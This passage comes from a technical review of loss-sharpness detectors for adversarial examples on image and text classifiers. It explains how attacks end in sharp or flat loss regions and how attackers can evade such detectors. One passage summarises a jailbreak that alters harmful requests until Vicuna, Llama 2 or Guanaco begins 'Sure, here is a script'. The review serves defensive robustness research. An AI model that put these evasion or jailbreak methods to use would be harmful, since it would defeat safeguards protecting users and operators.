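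So the detector can catch a confident adversarial example if the margin falls steeply enough around it for the search to reach the boundary. Neither formula predicts whether attacks lead to steep regions or flat ones, so that has to be measured.

The scores also depend on the scale of the logits. Suppose the nudge lowers one input's margin from 0.2 to −0.3 and another's from 2 to −0.2. Their scores are 0.26 and 0.67, so the second looks more suspicious. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no predictions, but the scores become 2.9 and 2.1, and now the first looks more suspicious. Two classifiers that make the same prediction on every input can therefore rank those inputs differently by sharpness.

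### The link to Fisher information

Fisher information is a statistical measure of how strongly a parameter affects the probabilities of different outcomes. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, treat the input as the parameter and the class as the outcome:

$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i \,(\nabla_x \ln p_i)(\nabla_x \ln p_i)^\top$$

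The gradient of ln *p*ᵢ is *J*ᵀ(*e*ᵢ − *p*), where *e*ᵢ is the one-hot vector of class *i*. Putting this into the sum and averaging over the classes gives

$$F(x) = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J$$

This is the first term of the curvature, so for a ReLU network the Fisher information equals the curvature of the loss almost everywhere.

The Fisher information describes how much a small change δ alters the model's whole set of probabilities. The usual measure of that alteration is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals the average rise in the loss over all possible labels, weighted by the model's original probabilities:

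$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i\left[\ell(x+\delta, i) - \ell(x, i)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

The detector uses only the predicted label's term from this average. That term has a slope, but the slopes cancel in the full average, leaving only the curvature.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, show that the greatest possible divergence within a small radius ε is approximately ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of *F*, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. They use that direction to generate training examples, because a change that raises the loss may leave the predicted label unchanged. For example, the nudge to the typical honest input multiplies the loss by seven but leaves the predicted label ahead by a margin of 4.

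Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues use the eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples, reasoning that a larger eigenvalue means greater vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue to rate whole classifiers. They argue that when the model is highly confident, the variance is small, "indicating a stable and robust region".

That inference is unsafe because of saturation. Zhang and colleagues' own approximation of the largest eigenvalue for a confident prediction is

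$$\lambda_{\max} \approx e^{-m}\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2$$

By this formula, a high-confidence adversarial example with a margin of 12 looks 400 times as robust as a clean input with a margin of 6 and the same slope. Doubling all the logits of the clean input doubles its margin and slope, which reduces the eigenvalue about a hundredfold without changing the distance to the boundary.

Their measurements seem to show the same problem. One of their ratings averages the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue over many images, so a higher rating should mean a more robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network VGG16 scored 97,686 and ResNet18 scored 125. VGG16 did resist the PGD attack better, but the attack still succeeded on 56% of images, compared with 89% for ResNet18. A few nearly certain predictions probably account for most of VGG16's rating, because their eigenvalues are almost zero and so have very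 large reciprocals.

*Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) uses a different matrix, the Fisher information of the model's *weights*, which is closer to weight sharpness than to input sharpness.

### Worst-case and random noise

A detector that adds random noise measures something different from one that searches for the worst nudge. For Gaussian noise *u* with a small standard deviation σ, the average rise in the loss is approximately

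$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x+u) - \ell(x)\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 \ell\right)$$

The slope doesn't appear, because *u* and −*u* are equally likely and their first-order effects cancel. This leaves the trace of the curvature matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. But the worst-case search uses the slope directly.

A single random nudge has only a weak first-order effect, because a random direction of length 1 in *d* dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√*d* along the gradient. The value of √*d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, 388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, and 152 for a 30-token text, which BERT represents with 23,040 numbers.

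Suppose the two-class example uses CIFAR-10 images. Random noise as long as the worst-case nudge typically moves the margin by about 0.04 instead of 2. For the adversarial example whose predicted class has just flipped, one noise sample typically changes the loss by 0.016, up or down. The average rise is only 0.00016, compared with 1.35 for the worst case. Averaging about 10,000 samples would reduce the random error to the size of the average rise. Pairing each noise sample with its negative removes most of that error, because the first-order effects cancel within each pair.

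Another solution is to use much more noise. Noise with a standard deviation of σ has a total length of about σ√*d*. Yu, Hu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to ImageNet photographs. For a photograph of the size above, this noise is about 39 units long, but it typically moves the image only 0.1 units along any particular direction.

The same square root appears in the distance to the decision boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, established early on that robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial changes are distinct properties. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved a quantitative relation. They choose a random subspace with *s* dimensions and look for the smallest change within it that flips the label. For a linear classifier,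 with high probability,

$$\text{distance within the subspace} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{s}} \times \text{distance to the nearest boundary}$$

This happens because projecting any fixed vector, including the one that points to the boundary, onto a random *s*-dimensional subspace keeps about √(*s*/*d*) of its length. Setting *s* = *d* gives the ordinary worst case, and *s* = 1 gives random noise, which has to be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case change. The formula is least precise at *s* = 1, because a single random direction may point towards the boundary or run almost parallel to it.

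The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is nearly flat. This condition concerns the shape of the boundary, not the curvature of the loss, and it becomes stricter as *s* shrinks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested the formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with as little as a hundredth of the dimensions. The measured distances were on average 0 to 10% above the predicted ones. Their estimates from two-dimensional slices suggest that the boundary is flat enough for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. For ImageNet that is still about 150 dimensions, so the evidence for a single random direction is weaker. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to Gaussian and other kinds of noise.

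An attacker doesn't need much control to do better than random noise. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the smallest change that flips the label is only about ten times as large as the smallest one in the full space. A detector that uses some gradient information, even in a crude search, should therefore find far steeper directions than one that samples at random.

Most input directions are almost completely flat. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) proves that the rank of the Fisher matrix, the number of independent directions in which it isn't zero, is smaller than the number of classes. The rank is therefore at most 9 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, and 999 for ImageNet, which has 150,528. A small move in any of the remaining directions leaves the model's probabilities unchanged to second order. When Grementieri and Fioresi moved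 MNIST digits in these directions, the images soon became meaningless to a person, but the model still classified them with high confidence.

For a ReLU network, the Hessian's low rank also limits how much curvature random noise can pick up. The trace is at most the number of nonzero eigenvalues times the largest one. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions and the Hessian has at most 9 nonzero eigenvalues, so curvature contributes on average at most 9/3,072, or 0.3%, as much in a random direction as in the most curved one.

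Random noise does not avoid saturation either, because the trace shrinks with confidence just as the slope does. In the CIFAR-10 version of the two-class example, the loss rises by an average of about 0.0000016 for the typical clean input and 0.000000004 for the high-confidence adversarial example, which is again 400 times lower.

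## Measurements of the loss surface during an attack

Theory does not settle whether attacks end in steep or flat parts of the loss surface, but measurements show that they can end in either, depending largely on when the attacker stops.

### Loss plots and label flips for text

Zheng and colleagues plotted the loss around honest and adversarial texts for BERT. The embeddings of a text have thousands of dimensions and a plot has room for two, so they chose two directions, α and β, and moved the input along both:

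$$V(i,j) = \ell(x + i\,\alpha + j\,\beta,\ y^*)$$

Here *i* and *j* run from −1 to 1, and *V* is the height of the surface. They first measured the surface for AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes, and BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose replacement words. The surface had a broad, flat bottom around clean texts but a narrow bottom with steep sides around adversarial texts. They found the same contrast on two sets of reviews and with two other word-swapping attacks, TextFooler and PWWS.

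They also perturbed each AG News text for up to 20 steps and recorded the share of texts that kept their original prediction. Predictions for adversarial texts changed sooner. This measurement is better evidence than the plots because it covers many texts and doesn't depend on two chosen directions. It is also less affected by saturation, since a label flips when the logits change order, however small the loss was beforehand.

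The plots are hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues don't say how they chose the directions α and β. If the directions were random, the plots would miss nearly all of the slope, because for a 30-token text a random plane contains only about 0.9% of the gradient's length. The loss axis goes up to 3, and random directions of length 1 would hardly produce rises on that scale, so the directions were probably longer or related to the gradient. The direction from the adversarial text back to the original, for example, would guarantee a steep rise because the predicted label has to change along the way.

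*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) instead uses the gradient for one axis and a random direction for the other, so its plots show the local slope. But no pair of directions can show that a surface is flat in every other direction, because a worst-case search can find a steep direction that both axes miss.

Zheng and colleagues proposed two explanations, that training moves honest inputs away from the boundary and that attackers stop once they have crossed it. The plots are consistent with both explanations but don't test them. All of the attacks stop when the label flips, so the contrast might hold for adversarial texts in general or only for those just across the boundary. Finding out would require letting an attack continue after the label flips.

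### What happens when the attack continues

For *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), Walter, Adilova and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet121 and VGG11) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They then ran PGD for 10 steps, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255, and measured the loss and the sharpness after every step.

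In all four networks tested on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose at first, as Zheng and colleagues would expect. It then began to fall around step 3 and ended close to zero, while the predicted label stayed wrong and the loss on the true label kept rising until it levelled off. Walter and colleagues call this final region an "uncanny valley" because the surface looks as flat there as it does around a good prediction. A single gradient step often ended near the peak in sharpness, so a one-step attack can leave an image in a sharp region while a ten-step attack leaves the same image in a flat one.

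Clean CIFAR-100 images started in fairly sharp regions, which Walter and colleagues connect with the networks' lower accuracy on that task. The attack still ended in a very flat region. A detector that rejects sharp inputs would therefore do especially badly here, because it would be more likely to reject clean images than finished adversarial examples.

Adversarial training delayed the fall in sharpness. Walter and colleagues trained versions of WideResNet-28-4 against pixel changes of between 1/255 and 8/255, then attacked them with 20 steps and a limit of 12/255. In networks trained against small changes, sharpness rose and fell as before, but peaked later. Adversarial examples for networks trained against 6/255 or more stayed in sharp regions. An attack with 50 steps and a limit of 24/255 reached flat regions in these networks too. That is three times the original limit, so the attacker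 has to change the image more visibly to reach a flat region.

They also attacked three seven-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. The attack, by Zou and colleagues, alters a harmful request until the model begins its reply with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is a script". They ran it for 100 steps on each of 100 requests and averaged the sharpness over tokens. For Vicuna, sharpness rose and then slowly fell. Guanaco showed this pattern less clearly, and the Llama 2 prompts stayed in comparatively sharp regions. For every model, though, some individual prompts went through a peak and then a valley.

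Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would reach flat regions in language models too. They compare the models' safety training to adversarial training, but the two are only loosely alike. The attack may be the main reason for the difference, because it has to swap whole tokens and so can't follow the gradient as closely as PGD does on pixels.

### Why the valley is flat

These results concern weight sharpness, not input sharpness. Walter and colleagues measured how the loss curves when the weights of the network's last layer change. Write *w* for those weights and φ for the features, meaning the numbers that the layer receives from the rest of the network. Their measure, relative sharpness, is the squared length of *w* times the trace of the loss's curvature matrix *H* with respect to *w*. For cross-entropy loss it has a simple form:

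$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H) = \|w\|^2 \cdot \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) \cdot \sum_i \phi_i^2$$

The middle factor depends only on the model's probabilities. It is large when the probability is split between classes, and it approaches zero when one class has nearly all of it. Weight sharpness therefore saturates just as the input's slope and curvature do.

Return to the two-class example, and suppose an attack takes an image from a typical honest prediction to a high-confidence mistake:

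| Stage of the attack | Original class's lead | Confidence in the predicted label | Middle factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 6 | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| Approaching the boundary | 2 | 88% | 0.21 |
| On the boundary | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Just across | −2 | 88% | 0.21 |
| End of the attack | −12 | 99.9994% | 0.00001 |

If the features keep the same length, changes in confidence alone are enough to make sharpness rise a hundredfold by the time the image reaches the boundary, then fall to 1/400 of its starting value.

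Walter and colleagues tracked the loss on the true label, but a detector could calculate relative sharpness from a single forward pass without knowing that label, because the formula doesn't include it.

The result is also relevant to inputs, because the curvature with respect to the input contains the same matrix of probabilities, diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ. If that matrix is almost zero, the surface is almost flat at that point in both senses, unless the logits are extremely sensitive to the input. How well Zheng and colleagues' wider search would work depends on how far the valley extends.

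### The later version

Walter, Adilova and colleagues expanded the study in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They now attribute the valley to confidence and identify the peak with the decision boundary. They also prove that in a ReLU network, if the curvature vanishes at the output, it vanishes in every earlier layer. The proof doesn't cover transformers such as BERT, because their attention layers can add curvature of their own. Estimates from 500 images showed the same rise and fall in four earlier layers of WideResNet-28-4 as in the last layer.

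A further result links weight sharpness to changes in the input. When the input changes, the features change, and the output layer multiplies the features by *w*. The effect on the logits is the same as if the features had stayed put and the weights had moved. Walter and colleagues use this to bound how much the loss can rise when an input *x* moves a distance of at most δ to *x′*:

$$\ell(x') - \ell(x) \le \frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3}{24 r^3}\,k\,m\,L^6$$

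Here *L* limits how fast the features can change with the input, *r* is the smallest length the feature vector can have, *k* is the number of classes and *m* is the number of features. The bound also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Low sharpness shrinks only the first term. If there are 10 classes and 512 features, *L* is 10 and *r* is 1, the second term alone allows the loss to rise by more than 3,000 for a change of length 0.025. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't meant to be tight in practice. The bound connects the two kinds of sharpness but doesn't give a useful safe distance.

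Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant, which makes the network more confident without changing its predictions, and followed the loss along a weak attack on each image. With a small constant, the loss rose steadily from the first step. With a constant of 50, it hardly changed for most of the path, then rose sharply. The width of this flat region varied from image to image and was generally greater for images with lower sharpness at the start, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. The relationship didn't hold between networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had flat regions about 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary ResNet-18, but its curvature was higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

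They tested for flatness with gradient-based attacks, because they thought computing the curvature with respect to the input would take too much computation. They reasoned that these attacks should fail on a truly flat surface. PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-18 on every image. After they multiplied the last layer's weights by 100, the network resisted PGD on 93% of images, as many as it classified correctly without an attack. The rescaled network was no more robust, because every adversarial example made on the original network still fooled it. PGD failed because it had lost the gradient it follows, as Croce and Hein found with other overconfident classifiers.

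That experiment is a concern for anyone using a sharpness detector, because the detector's search is a version of PGD. On the rescaled network, the detector would probably measure almost no rise in the loss around both clean and adversarial images.

Walter and colleagues also tried relative sharpness as a detector. A single threshold separated clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy on WideResNet-28-4. They don't say which side of the threshold counts as adversarial, but their curves imply that it is the flat side, the opposite of Zheng and colleagues' rule. In the 2024 version, they had already noted that strong attacks that end in a valley are easier to detect because of this flatness.

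They present the 92% figure as preliminary, and it depends on the attack going all the way into the valley. Sharpness starts at the clean level, rises above it, then falls below it. On the way down it has to pass the clean level again, with the label already wrong. An attacker who stops there would produce an image with nearly the same relative sharpness as a clean one.

Flat weights can still be a good sign in comparisons of whole models. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a correlation of 0.85 between flatness and robustness across many adversarially trained models. This is compatible with the valley, since a model can be robust and flat on average but flat at a particular input only because it is confident in a wrong answer. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) also links flatness to confidence, and uses the link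 in fine-tuning, where confidence in correct knowledge helps a model keep that knowledge as its weights change.

### Noise and distance on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues' detector combines a noise test with a count of attack steps. They measured both while attacking ResNet-101 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, for up to 400 steps. At different stages of the attack, they added Gaussian noise to the altered image and measured the total change in the class probabilities. They also counted the gradient steps needed to move the image into a randomly chosen class.

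They designed their attack to swap the probabilities of the true class and the target class and leave the rest alone, rather than make the classifier certain of the wrong class. For example, if the classifier gave "panda" 75% and "gibbon" 1%, the goal was 1% for "panda" and 75% for "gibbon". The classifier's confidence was therefore about the same for a successful adversarial image as for the original photograph.

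Even so, noise changed the predictions for these images far more than for unaltered photographs, and continuing the attack didn't make the predictions more stable. The model was similarly confident on both groups, so the difference must come from the shape of the loss surface around the images. This is some of the best evidence that sharpness can provide information that confidence doesn't.

Yu and colleagues add that the adversarial images would have been easier to catch if the attack had aimed for full certainty. This is consistent with the uncanny valley because their noise is large. Even where the loss is flat at a confidently misclassified image, large noise can carry the image out of that narrow flat region and back towards its original class. The probabilities then change almost completely, whereas they change less for an image that began at 75%.

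The attacker then accounted for the noise test by adding a penalty for instability. After about 100 steps, noise changed the classifier's output no more for the adversarial images than for unmodified photographs, and later it changed the output less. Over the same period, the number of steps needed to move an adversarial image into a random class rose well above that for unmodified photographs. Without the penalty, the two numbers had been about the same.

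| Images | Change under noise | Steps to a random class |
|---|---|---|
| Honest photographs | small | few |
| Adversarial, attacker ignores the noise test | large | few |
| Adversarial, attacker penalises instability | small | many |

Yu and colleagues write that noise could "perfectly separate" clean images from adversarial images made by an attacker who ignores the test. Their plots don't establish this, because they show only the median and the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile. The 60% of images outside that range could overlap considerably.

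### Are honest inputs near a boundary or far from one?

Yu and colleagues assume that clean images lie close to a decision boundary, while Zheng and colleagues assume that clean inputs lie relatively far from one. Both assumptions can be right because the two groups compare clean inputs with different adversarial examples.

An input's distance from the nearest boundary can reveal an attack by being unusually small or unusually large. Suppose an honest image is 1 unit from the boundary. DeepFool would push it about 0.02 units past the boundary, while an attacker who wants the adversarial example to survive random noise might push it 3 units into the wrong class.

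The kind of movement also matters, because a boundary that is close in the worst direction is usually far away in a random one. An unaltered photograph's label can therefore be easy to change with an attack but hard to change with random noise. Yu and colleagues also count the steps needed to reach a chosen class, whereas Zheng and colleagues accept any change of label.

Some of the disagreement is real, though, because the distances vary with the data and the classifier. Yu and colleagues report that neither of their assumptions holds for CIFAR-10. They expect CIFAR-10 images to lie further from a boundary than ImageNet photographs because they have far fewer dimensions, and their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerates much less random noise. Clean CIFAR-10 images also needed an excessive number of steps to change class, even when any other class would do, which Yu and colleagues attribute to saturated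 probabilities.

In their tests, changing the label of a clean CIFAR-10 image took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 seconds for adversarial images made with PGD and 9.6 seconds for those made with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which they say pushes images much further past the boundary. Because the clean average falls between the other two, a single cutoff on running time would catch one kind of adversarial image and miss the other. The times also depend partly on confidence, so they are a poor measure of distance to the boundary.

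### Attacks that look for flat regions

PGD reaches flat regions as a side effect of raising the loss. Some attackers look for flat regions deliberately, to make their adversarial examples transfer between models rather than to evade detectors. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then uses it on a model they can't. Many such examples fail because they exploit quirks of the surrogate. An example in a flat region should transfer better, because small differences between the two models are less likely to undo the misclassification.

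Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, build this into the attack. To make the surrogate predict a target label *t*, they solve

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ \max_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n}\ \ell(x'+n,\ t)$$

At each step, the attack finds the nearby change *n* that does most to undo the mistake, then adjusts *x′* to withstand it. Once the surrogate predicts *t*, the inner maximum is the same quantity that Zheng and colleagues' detector searches for, except that the region has a different shape. The attack therefore lowers the detector's score without using any information about the detector. In most of the experiments, both limits were 16/255, so the attack aimed for a mistake that would survive any further change within the attack's own size limit. The method improved targeted attacks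 on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, by 22% over the comparison method.

The match is weaker for an attack that accepts any wrong label. For this kind of attack, Qin and colleagues keep the loss on the *true* label high throughout the region. A third class could still become more likely than the predicted one nearby, and the detector would measure that as a steep rise in the loss.

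Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalise steepness directly:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon}\left[\ell(x', y) - \lambda \max_{\|x''-x'\|_p \le \zeta} \|\nabla \ell(x'', y)\|_2\right]$$

The attack seeks a high loss on the true label *y*, minus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the largest gradient within a distance ζ. Finding that gradient exactly is impractical, so the attack samples nearby points at random instead. Adding the penalty to two existing attacks raised their average success rates on seven other models by 5.3% and 7.2%.

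The choice of label makes this penalty especially awkward for a sharpness detector. The gradient of the loss on the *predicted* label shrinks as the model becomes confident in it. The gradient of the loss on the true label does not. When the model is nearly certain of a wrong class, it is approximately

$$\nabla_x \ell(x, y) \approx \nabla_x\,(z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y)$$

This is the slope of the wrong class's lead over the true class, and it isn't multiplied by a factor that saturates. Penalising it flattens the lead itself, which makes it harder for a detector's search to reach the boundary.

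*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) cites the success of both attacks as evidence that flatness and transfer are correlated. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) each propose a new attack and present loss plots in which its examples lie on flatter peaks than examples from earlier attacks do.

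The evidence for flatness has two weaknesses. Qin and colleagues plot the loss along one random direction and Ge and colleagues along two, but random directions reveal little about the worst case. All of these plots also show the loss on the surrogate model, while a detector would measure it on the model under attack. An example from the middle of a flat region on one model could be just across the decision boundary on another, where its score would be high.

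Neither side has supplied the direct test that would settle the matter. Zheng and colleagues tested their detector only on word-swapping attacks. Qin and colleagues list no sharpness detectors among the defenses, only adversarially trained models and methods that transform or clean up the input. Ge and colleagues list only adversarially trained models.

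## Tests against attackers unaware of the detector

Attackers unaware of the detector are its easiest test. If it does well, existing attacks leave a trace it can detect, which makes it useful against people who download an attack and run it unchanged. But the test doesn't show whether an attacker could remove that trace, because no attacker in it tries to. The result also applies only to the attacks tested, since the loss surface around an adversarial example depends heavily on the attack.

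### The sharpness detector on text

Zheng and colleagues tested their detector on AG News and two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). For both film collections, the classifier labels the text as positive or negative.

They fine-tuned BERT on each collection and attacked it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and TextFooler-adj. PWWS chooses which words to replace based on their importance and on how replacing them affects the prediction, and it replaces very few words. TextFooler-adj is TextFooler with stricter limits on changes to meaning and grammar.

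For IMDB and AG News, the test set had 2,000 clean texts and 2,000 adversarial ones. For SST-2, Zheng and colleagues built a balanced set from all 1,872 test sentences. Of the adversarial texts, they kept only those that fooled the classifier. The attacker knew nothing about the detector, but Zheng and colleagues had tuned the detector on examples of the attack.

They then repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but was trained more extensively. The table gives the AUC in percent.

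| Classifier and texts | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextFooler-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.7 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 75.1 |
| BERT, IMDB | 94.5 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| BERT, AG News | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 77.5 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 88.4 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 78.4 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 90.4 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 76.4 |

The detector does well against the first three attacks and much worse against TextFooler-adj. The one good result against TextFooler-adj, 90.7% on IMDB, drops to 78.4% when RoBERTa replaces BERT.

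Zheng and colleagues compared their detector with five older ones. MD and RDE measure how closely a text's internal representation resembles those of normal texts, and MDRE combines several such measures. FGWS looks for rare words, because attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. DISP is a network trained to detect replaced words. It outputs only a yes or no, so it has no AUC, and Zheng and colleagues list none for MDRE either. Against the first three attacks on BERT, the sharpness detector's AUC was between 3.0 and 9.4 points higher than the best of MD, RDE and FGWS.

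They also report an average improvement of 6.6 points in F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. That figure seems to depend on which older detectors are included in the average. The average improvement over the best older detector in each of the twelve tests on BERT is 3.2 points.

Against TextFooler-adj, other detectors sometimes beat the sharpness detector. On BERT, RDE has a higher AUC on SST-2 (77.1% compared with 75.1%), and FGWS has a slightly higher one on AG News (73.2% compared with 72.8%). The sharpness detector's F1 on AG News is 70.2%, compared with the 66.7% that flagging every text in a balanced set would give.

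### Why the stricter attack is harder to detect

Zheng and colleagues say the stricter limits make TextFooler-adj's examples less detectable, but don't explain why the limits should affect sharpness. A detector of rare words might do worse because the attack has fewer odd words to choose from. But TextFooler-adj stops when the label flips, just as TextFooler does, so its examples should also be close to the boundary, where the loss is steep.

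The choice of texts may be part of the cause. Strict limits make an attack fail more often, and it probably succeeds mainly on texts that were already near a decision boundary. If the clean half of the test set consisted of the originals of those texts, the loss would have risen sharply around the clean texts too. This is only a guess, because Zheng and colleagues don't say how they chose the clean texts, but it would explain why most of the other detectors also got worse. For example, RDE's AUC on AG News fell from 94.5% against TextFooler to 67.0% against TextFooler-adj.

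Some of the printed results also conflict with the description of the test sets. On a balanced set, a detector with accuracy *a* must have an F1 between 2 − 1/*a* and 1/(2 − *a*). DISP's accuracy against TextFooler-adj on AG News is 85.8%, which requires an F1 of at least 83.4%, but the printed F1 is 61.5%. Either that test had far fewer adversarial texts than honest ones or one of the figures is wrong. The sharpness detector's printed accuracy against TextFooler, with RoBERTa on IMDB, is 80.1%, which allows an F1 of at most 83.4%, but the printed F1 is 84.8%. This second discrepancy is small, but discrepancies of that size mean that differences of one or two points between detectors in these tables shouldn't carry much weight.

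### How much the adaptive steps contribute

To measure the effect of the shrinking steps and early stopping, Zheng and colleagues removed them and reran the detector on BERT against only BERT-Attack. The last column gives the best AUC among the older detectors in the same test.

| Texts | With adaptive steps | With fixed steps | Best older detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
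| IMDB | 95.7 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| AG News | 98.7 | 92.4 | 94.6 |

With fixed steps, the sharpness detector performs worse than an older detector on all three datasets, so its whole advantage in this test comes from the rule for choosing steps.

The size of the effect is puzzling. If performance depends mainly on the number of steps multiplied by their size, as Zheng and colleagues found, one step of 0.02 should work about as well as ten steps of 0.002. The adaptive rule can't shrink the first step, so a one-step detector is nearly the same with or without the rule. Perhaps the fixed-step detector did badly because it used a number and size of steps that suited the adaptive one. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they tuned it separately.

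### The missing comparison with confidence

The five older detectors do not include one that simply rejects texts on which the classifier has low confidence. That comparison is the most important one because sharpness and confidence rank inputs identically whenever the search lowers every margin by the same amount.

Confidence alone could well be a strong baseline here. All four attacks stop once the label flips, so many of the adversarial texts probably have a small margin, and a confidence threshold would catch those without any search. The AUCs of 91.7% to 98.8% show that the score separates these adversarial texts from clean ones, but not how much the search contributes to that separation.

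Zheng and colleagues could have answered this question with little extra work, since their detector already computes the confidence before it starts to search. A more informative test would compare clean and adversarial texts with equal confidence scores. Any remaining difference in sharpness would have to come from the shape of the loss surface.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The balanced test sets don't show how many alarms would be false in normal use, where attacks are rare. If a share *q* of inputs is adversarial, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false positive rate, then

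$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{qD}{qD + (1-q)F}$$

Zheng and colleagues measured the share of unaltered texts that pass when the threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of adversarial ones. On IMDB texts attacked with PWWS, 80.1% of unaltered texts passed, a false positive rate of 19.9%.

Suppose a website screens one million reviews, of which 1,000 are adversarial. The detector catches 950 of them, but it also rejects 19.9% of the 999,000 honest reviews, or about 198,800. Only about 0.5% of the roughly 199,750 alarms are real, so a person checking them would read around 210 reviews for each attack found.

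The table repeats the calculation for other tests on BERT, at three different rates of attack.

| Test | False positive rate | Real alarms if 1 in 2 inputs is adversarial | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PWWS | 31.7% | 75% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 19.9% | 83% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| AG News, PWWS | 5.4% | 95% | 15% | 1.7% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 3.9% | 96% | 20% | 2.4% |

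Even for the detector's best result, in the last row, about 98% of alarms are false when one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Zheng and colleagues didn't publish these false positive rates for TextFooler-adj, but the lower AUCs suggest they would be considerably higher.

An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then catch fewer attacks. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be real. A test with 2,000 benign texts can't measure this rate reliably, because it would produce only about two false alarms. A reliable measurement would require tens of thousands of benign texts, preferably including the misspelled, ambiguous and badly written ones that a real service receives.

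The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens to the inputs flagged by mistake. It might be acceptable to send 4% of news stories to a slower but more robust classifier, but not to refuse to publish 20% of honest reviews.

### Later tests of text detectors

Independent tests of the sharpness detector appear scarce. Newer studies have re-tested some competing detectors, and their results support the general idea that adversarial texts are unstable.

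*RedHerring Attack* (2025) re-tested three other detectors, including FGWS, on balanced sets of up to 1,000 original and 1,000 adversarial texts. FGWS classified 80% to 90% of the texts correctly, which matched or exceeded its published results. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on BERT, FGWS's accuracy ranged from 64% to 83%, and on AG News it never exceeded 75%. The two studies used different set-ups, so their results could both be correct. But an older detector's score can evidently change by ten points or more between set-ups, which is more than the sharpness detector's lead in most of its tests.

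In the same re-test, published results didn't always hold for other texts. WDR, a detector that measures how the logits change when words are removed, did well on AG News, as its designers had reported, but its accuracy varied on the other datasets.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) hides the words that matter most to the classifier and measures how far the text's embedding moves. Adversarial texts were about twice as sensitive to this as clean ones. GPS measures changes in the embedding rather than the loss, so this result supports the sharpness detector only indirectly. The GPS results also give a reason to doubt that the sharpness detector would work equally well on attacks that change individual characters. For attacks that replace words, GPS detected them more accurately when it was better at finding the changed words (correlation above 0.65), but for character attacks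 the correlation was slightly negative. Zheng and colleagues tested only word replacement and list attacks on characters and whole sentences as future work.

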